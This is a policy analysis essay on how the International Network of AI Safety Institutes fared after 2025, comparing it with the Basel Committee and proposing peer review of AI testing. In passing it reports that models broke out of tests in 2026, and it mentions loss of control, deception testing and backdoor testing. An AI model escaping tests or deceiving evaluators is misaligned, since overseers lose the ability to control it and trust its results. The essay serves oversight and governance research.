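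Carney had a related idea, a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board. On 22 September Solomon discussed it with other G7 ministers and said the body would evaluate AI models before their release. When a reporter asked the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots, and to $150 million for the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). The $150 million is three times what Canada had promised its own institute over five years.

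The board was still only a proposal, and Canada's two later agreements with other governments, in October and November, don't mention it. Choosing the G7 also brings back the original difficulty, because the United States is a member and Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI. Without American consent, the board would have to rely on American companies to volunteer their unreleased models.

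The October agreement was with Britain. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) renews the two institutes' commitment to working together and commits them to regular exchanges on what advanced models can do and how to test them. The two governments are only "exploring" the most interesting parts, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and gave no date or budget for either.

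They were more definite about sensitive reports, which will go through Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This is close to what Thurnherr had recommended. The choice has little to do with distrust of Washington, since the United States belongs to Five Eyes. France, Japan, Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU are not members and would have been outside this channel under any US president.

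On 9 November Macron hosted a meeting that produced the firmest text so far, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also committed to a common framework for managing risks, including the risk that people lose control of a model. The Dutch list has nine governments, including Canada, France, Japan and Britain. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, named only six countries, without Britain or Japan, but the Dutch list is probably more reliable because the Netherlands signed the text itself.

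The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States didn't sign the declaration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google and Meta did not. The companies that signed agreed to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to be able to shut their models down. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

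The companies' signatures, which the Network never had, might give foreign institutes access that the US government wouldn't arrange. But in June Anthropic obeyed export controls it thought were unwarranted, so an American company can keep its promise in Paris only while the US government allows it to.

### Failure of the Network, or its offspring

Eight of the nine members signed either the Call or the Paris Declaration, and Canada signed both. Korea was on neither list. One reading is that this proves the Network played no part in keeping its members committed to AI safety. Governments that wanted promises about dangerous AI already had the Network for that purpose, but they made those promises elsewhere. The Call doesn't name the Network, and its signatories would be unlikely to ask the UN to explore a new institution if they thought the Network could do the job.

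The declaration's promise to publish results also makes the Network look timid. In February 2026 the Network's members still hadn't settled what evaluators should share. Nine months later, four of them agreed to a standard format at a meeting where the United States signed nothing. The Americans may have been the obstacle, but four members can also agree more easily than ten, and the alarm that autumn would have made any group bolder.

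The other reading is that the new forums grew out of ties the Network had created. The Paris Declaration gives this some support, because it recognises the Network's role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable. Someone who helped draft it knew of the institutes' work and thought it worth building on. People who have compared their code and found out why their scores differ are better placed to write common testing standards than a president who calls for them in a speech.

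The history of the other agreements fits this reading badly. Britain and Canada first announced their partnership in May 2024, six months before the Network's launch. Støre and Carney could talk by phone without an institute. Norway has never had a seat in the Network, yet it helped start the Call, signed it in Paris, and three days later agreed with Britain to share methods of testing AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out that agreement, states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Of the Call's 21 first signatories, 16 had no seat of their own in the Network, although several are in the EU, which has one.

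Both readings also overstate the Network's role. The governments had new reasons of their own to act in the autumn of 2026: models had broken out of tests, voters were frightened, and Washington had shown that it could switch off the best models without asking anyone. Those reasons would have led to some kind of meeting even if the Network had never existed, and probably even if it had worked perfectly, because its members are technical bodies that can't commit a prime minister to anything.

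The second reading could still gain support. The Paris signatories need someone to design a standard format and a repository. If the British, Canadian, French and Japanese institutes base these on the guide they finished with the other members in July, the Network will have laid the groundwork for a firmer commitment than its own. They could instead start again with the companies, in which case it would be hard to say what the meetings in San Francisco, San Diego and Seoul had contributed.

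## Whether the Basel comparison carries over to AI institutes

The other nine members' record can't show whether ties between institutes would hold a reluctant member to its promises, because none of the nine was reluctant. Bank supervisors have been through many more changes of government, and some people who write about AI look to them for a model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on bank regulation in designing an early-warning system for advanced AI, and Microsoft included a chapter on the Basel Committee and related bodies in a book on governing AI. Applied to the Network, the hopeful argument is:

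1. Bank supervisors share expertise and have met regularly in Basel for decades.
2. Their ties made it costly for any of them to depart from what the group had agreed.
3. That cost outlasted changes of government.
4. AI institutes have the same kind of ties.
5. So AI institutes will also keep their commitments when governments change.

The Basel record only partly supports the second and third premises. Supervisors kept attending meetings and agreeing on standards under unfriendly governments, but they were much less reliable at turning those standards into domestic rules. Still, a Network whose members reliably attended and agreed would be worth having. The claim that AI institutes have the same kind of ties is a bigger problem. Their staff share expertise and meet, but ties between bank supervisors are strong largely because of facts about banking that may have no equivalent in AI.

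### Officials whom ministers can redirect

If other supervisors think badly of a Canadian bank rule, Canada's head of supervision has a reason to change it and usually the legal power to do so. Supervisors can also demand a bank's records, restrict its business and fine it. Most AI institutes have no such powers over AI companies and can't require them to be examined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 23 provisions that set up safety institutes, testing toolkits and similar arrangements without requiring anyone to do anything. It found independent evaluation mostly in financial supervision and data protection. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the strongest evaluation duties come from the central bank, which requires outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year.

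Independence probably matters more than power when a government changes. Because independent officials have secure posts, secure budgets and duties set by law, they can keep doing a job that ministers want done differently. A governor of the Federal Reserve serves a term of up to 14 years, and the Fed doesn't need Congress to approve its budget. The US centre, an office inside the Commerce Department, had no such protection, and Lutnick could give it new tasks by issuing a statement.

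Lutnick made the decision, but any embarrassment fell on the centre's staff, who had to face colleagues from nine other institutes. He had no working relationship with those colleagues to lose.

The British institute is not much better protected. Rost counted two shifts in its mandate in 15 months. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued that the British institute and the EU's AI Office could build links with each other into the way they worked, because both were barely a year old and still "institutionally flexible". That flexibility does let them build links, but it also lets a minister remove them.

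The Basel cases also give some reason to doubt that independence is essential. Japan's bank supervisor answers to a minister, yet Japan had the best record of adopting Basel standards. The United States had one of the worst, even though its central bank is among the most independent in the world. The Fed's independence let Yellen refuse McHenry, but the Fed still couldn't get a rule past Congress and the banks.

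Independence can also erode. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Fed to submit its major bank rules to the White House for review, but exempted its interest rate decisions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* gives another example, from the American council that decides which financial firms are important enough to need extra supervision. The council tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of this in 2026.

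There is also a democratic objection to independence. Governments made central banks independent partly because politicians tend to want easy credit before elections, and most people could agree that this was a problem. People agree much less about what AI testing is for, so an institute that could ignore an elected government's view of its purpose would be hard to defend. A narrower form of independence seems easier to justify, in which ministers decide what the institute studies, but the institute reaches its own conclusions and decides when to publish them.

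### Scores without a pass mark

Basel reviewers can often work out exactly what a deviation is worth, but AI test scores are much less precise. Suppose an institute has a test of 40 questions. Following the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it keeps 12 of them for the final run, and the model gets six right. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the score, is:

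√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.14

The usual margin of error is about twice that, so the model's true score could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. If a second institute reported 70%, its reviewers couldn't tell whether the difference came from its testing method or from chance. With 1,000 questions and 300 in the final run, the margin shrinks to about six points either way, and a 20-point gap would need an explanation other than chance. The guide warns that the share of questions to hold back is a rule of thumb and that the number held back matters more.

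The other problem, which more data wouldn't solve, is the lack of a pass mark. A bank whose capital is below the 8% minimum is in breach, but if a model can do 30% of a set of hacking tasks, there is no agreed standard for deciding whether that is too many. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that the acceptable level of risk is mostly a question of values and that the Network should leave it alone. That may be sensible for a technical group, but it means members make no commitment about how much risk to accept, so none can be in breach of one.

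Tests also go out of date much faster than capital ratios, as the first joint test showed. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a group of vetted independent researchers, housed in the EU's AI institutions, to keep evaluation standards current. The Network has no such group, so a member accused of ignoring an agreed method could often reply, perhaps correctly, that the method was obsolete.

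However, AI testing differs less from banking than it seems to. Banks' internal models posed a similar problem because foreign supervisors couldn't see inside them. Reviewers can also check how an institute ran a test even when they can't say what the score should have been. For example, they can find out whether the institute adjusted its prompts using the final test questions, or whether a person checked the marking done by an AI.

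### Companies concentrated in two countries

Every large member of the Basel Committee has important banks of its own, and most also host branches of foreign banks. By contrast, nearly all the most advanced AI models come from American and Chinese companies. China has been on the Basel Committee since 2009 but isn't in the Network. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested including it at a lower level, perhaps through particular Chinese research institutions, but the Network still had only its ten founding members in July 2026.

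This concentration makes the United States' choices matter far more than other members'. Japan's banks are safer because Japan adopted the last Basel package, even though the United States hasn't. Japan's AI institute can't protect Japan this way, because it can test American models only when American companies let it. The network would lose a useful partner if Kenya stopped testing, but foreign institutes would lose much of what they exist to test if American companies stopped giving them access.

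Some of the proposed penalties would also affect the wrong countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) mentions that future rules might limit access to powerful AI in places that govern it badly. This would give a country that imports its AI a strong incentive to govern it well, but would give the United States almost none.

The best argument for the Basel comparison is that American companies want to sell their models everywhere. The United States used access to its market to make foreign countries supervise their banks properly, and the EU, the only Network member with both a huge market and a law on general-purpose models, could do something similar with AI. But the EU could put this regulatory pressure on companies without the Network, and Washington would probably see it as hostile. The pressure might keep some testing going in America, but it would be odd to credit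 the ties between institutes for that.

### Nobody to punish a weak institute

Lenders who distrusted Japanese banks once charged them extra, but probably no one would charge an AI company extra because its government had a poor testing institute.

Customers might give AI companies a reason to defend the institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the institutes with the US agency that crash-tests cars and gives them up to five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly and use good ratings in their advertising. If AI companies did the same, they would want the institute that tested them to be respected, and might complain if a government weakened it.

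The comparison is a little generous, because the car agency can also order recalls. AI companies also may not need a government's approval for their advertising, because they can use private testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes several, such as Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. Private testers set up a forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. A customer wanting proof that a model is safe might be satisfied with a report from one of them, in which case the fate of the US centre would matter little to the market.

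The lack of investors may not weaken the analogy much, though. Investors have done little in recent years to punish countries that fell short of Basel standards, and the Basel Committee has lasted anyway.

### Two years against five decades

The Basel Committee had met 40 or 50 times before it agreed on its first capital standard in 1988. At about two full meetings a year, the Network would hold its fortieth in the 2040s.

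Defenders of the Network can reply that the Basel Committee also started with very little. In 1977 it had no common capital standard or peer review, and anyone judging it then would have badly underestimated it. The Network wrote its first guide in 20 months, which is quick by comparison.

This is a fair reply to the claim that the Network will never achieve much, but it doesn't help us judge the effect of the events of 2025. American supervisors had been going to Basel for 42 years when McHenry told the Fed to stop negotiating. The Network was two months old when its leading member changed governments. Its members were also building ties from scratch, whereas bank supervisors already had powers, staff and established jobs at home when they first met.

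AI governance may not have decades for practice. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that nuclear safety and similar fields built trust over decades, often after accidents, while AI governance needs it before accidents happen. Mengesha proposes a registry where companies, government agencies and others would file advance plans stating what would make them act and how. This might improve coordination a good deal even if nobody were legally bound.

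An institute could use such a registry to make a much clearer promise than any in the mission statement. For instance, it might file a plan to warn the other members within two days if it found that a model already on sale could help someone make a biological weapon. A new government could withdraw the plan, but the other members would see the withdrawal, a signal they did not have in 2025.

### Proposals for a stronger Network

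Several think tanks published ideas for the Network just before its first meeting. CSIS wanted members to meet about every six months and thought the members that contributed most should have the most say. Under that rule, the United States would have lost influence as it contributed less, which is roughly what happened when Britain took over as coordinator.

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a small secretariat with permanent posts for the members with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and rotating posts for one to three others. They also suggested joint funding, voluntary at first. *Safer together*, by the nonprofit The Future Society, sets out three options: members could take turns hosting the secretariat, one country could host it permanently, or an organisation such as the OECD could house it. Taking turns spreads influence but loses experience at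 every handover. A single host may favour its own interests. An international organisation could collect contributions in proportion to GDP but might be slow and pay less attention to the most advanced models.

The OECD option is closest to the Basel arrangement, in which the Bank for International Settlements houses the secretariat and members lend most of its staff. It might have kept joint tests going after July 2025, since somebody would have had the job of organising the next one, but it wouldn't have changed Lutnick's instructions. The IAPS version could have made things worse, because the Network would have relied on permanent staff from an American institute of about a dozen people just as Washington lost interest in it. The AI summits have a similar weakness. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that host-driven agendas and an improvised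 secretariat limit what the summits achieve in the long run.

Under mutual recognition of test results, if the British institute tested a model, other members would accept the results instead of repeating the test. *Safer together* suggested this for the whole Network, and Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues suggested it for Britain and the EU. Companies would have reason to like it because, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes, they won't want to give each institute access in a different way or undergo repeated tests that produce the same evidence.

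Bank supervisors can rely on a foreign bank's home supervisor because they know roughly how that supervisor works, whereas the AI institutes got different scores from the same model in their first joint test. The EU's AI Office is also a regulator, so a company might stop volunteering its models to the UK institute if the results could lead to an EU fine.

Mutual recognition would have done little in early 2025 because there were few evaluations to recognise. The British institute had tested 16 models by that March, but the AI Office had not yet run a technical evaluation. Recognition might have mattered in 2026. If European regulators had been accepting the US centre's published results, American companies would have been worse off when the centre stopped publishing, and their complaints would have carried more weight in Washington than those of foreign officials.

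In July 2024, and again that October, leading AI companies asked Congress to give the American institute a statutory basis. According to CSIS, the October letter's signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they wanted this done by the end of the year. Congress didn't do it. A statute would have given the institute the kind of legal footing that bank supervisors have in their own countries, which most of them had before the Basel Committee existed.

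A law would probably have mattered more in 2025 than anything else on this list, because it would have restrained the government that changed course. If Congress had required the institute to publish its evaluations and work with foreign partners, Lutnick could not have lawfully dropped those tasks on his own. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts the EU and Korea, which centre their policy on comprehensive AI laws, with the United States, which relies on executive action and existing agencies.

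Even so, a law can be as loosely worded as Korea's, and a government may not respect it. Congress recognised USAID as an independent agency in 1998, but the administration dismantled it in 2025. If a law did hold, the US institute would also depend less on the Network for stability, since an American court could protect it in ways that foreign colleagues couldn't.

### How a peer review of testing might run

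Peer review has the best record of any Basel mechanism for changing members' behaviour, but CSIS, IAPS and The Future Society did not propose it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* came closer. It cited bodies that monitor countries' rules on money laundering, aviation and shipping as models for AI. But those bodies review regulation, and most AI institutes don't regulate, so their peers would have to review their testing instead.

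Adan and colleagues have already done something like this from the outside. They drew up five conditions for a fair joint test, such as giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each publish separately, and applied them to Kenya's part in the 2025 test of agents. Judging by the public record, none was fully met. Kenya had written new tasks, for example, but had no documented right to run them again.

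A review by members could borrow the Basel procedure and run roughly like this:

1. Four reviewers from other institutes choose three tests that the institute finished in the past two years, all on models that are now on sale. This avoids most of the secrecy around unreleased models, although Thurnherr would still have institutes decide case by case whether to share detailed results after release.
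2. The institute hands over its plans, logs, settings and reports for those tests.
3. The reviewers repeat part of one test and see whether the result falls within the margin of error. At least two of them need experience of running models, and others should know the languages involved.
4. The institute sees draft grades and has two months to correct what it can, for instance by publishing a missing margin of error.
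5. The other members approve the report without the reviewed member's vote, and publish it with the institute's response.

If each reviewer spent six weeks on each review and every member were reviewed once every three years, the reviewers' work would total about 80 weeks a year across the Network, equivalent to less than two full-time staff. This would be a very small burden for the British institute, which has over 100 technical staff according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, but a noticeable one for smaller institutes.

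The Network's guide could supply most of the standard, but it doesn't cover political interference. For that, members could adapt the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers working inside AI companies. Its more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, wanted these testers to have full editorial control and protection from retaliation. Companies could remove material only temporarily and for reasons such as security or privacy. Much the same conditions would make sense between an institute and its minister.

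| What reviewers would grade | What they would check | What would lower the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Whether the institute wrote down its purpose and method before testing | It chose the purpose after seeing the results |
| Test questions | Whether it kept separate questions for the final run | It adjusted its prompts on the final questions |
| Marking | Whether people checked the AI marker in every language | It tested in Kiswahili but checked only English answers |
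| Uncertainty | Whether it reported a margin of error | It published a single score |
| Records | Whether it kept full logs, settings and the model's version | Nobody else could repeat the test |
| Editorial control | Who could change or hold back findings | A minister removed a finding that was merely embarrassing |
| Publication | How many finished tests it published | It published none for a year without a security reason |

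### What a government set on changing course could still do

If members had agreed to all this in San Francisco and the US centre had been reviewed in the second half of 2025, it might well have earned good grades. Its staff knew how to test models, and the Network later based much of its guide on their draft. Lutnick had changed which subjects the centre worked on and what it sought abroad, but a review of method would not have covered either change. The centre could, for example, have received top marks for testing Chinese models for backdoors very carefully.

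Members could add a grade for coverage, recording whether an institute still tested for the dangers it had named at the launch. But governments would resist letting foreigners grade their priorities, and the phrase "in line with our mandates" in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) suggests they wouldn't have agreed to it. Even Basel reviewers grade a country against standards it has accepted.

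A government that disliked the review could limit its effect in other ways. It could leave the director's post empty until the institute had no tests to review, or insist on a weaker standard, since the Network works by agreement. It could also accept a bad grade and defend it in public, as the European Commission did in 2014. As a last resort, it could leave the Network, which would harm it much less than leaving the Basel Committee would harm a country with big international banks.

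A review would have had a better chance of working in 2026. By then the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, which may have been neglect as much as policy. The members of Congress who began asking about the halt in August could have quoted a report in which nine other institutes gave the centre the lowest grade for publication. Embarrassment would have had more effect on neglect than on a policy that Lutnick had announced himself, because an administration can fix neglect without admitting that it was wrong.
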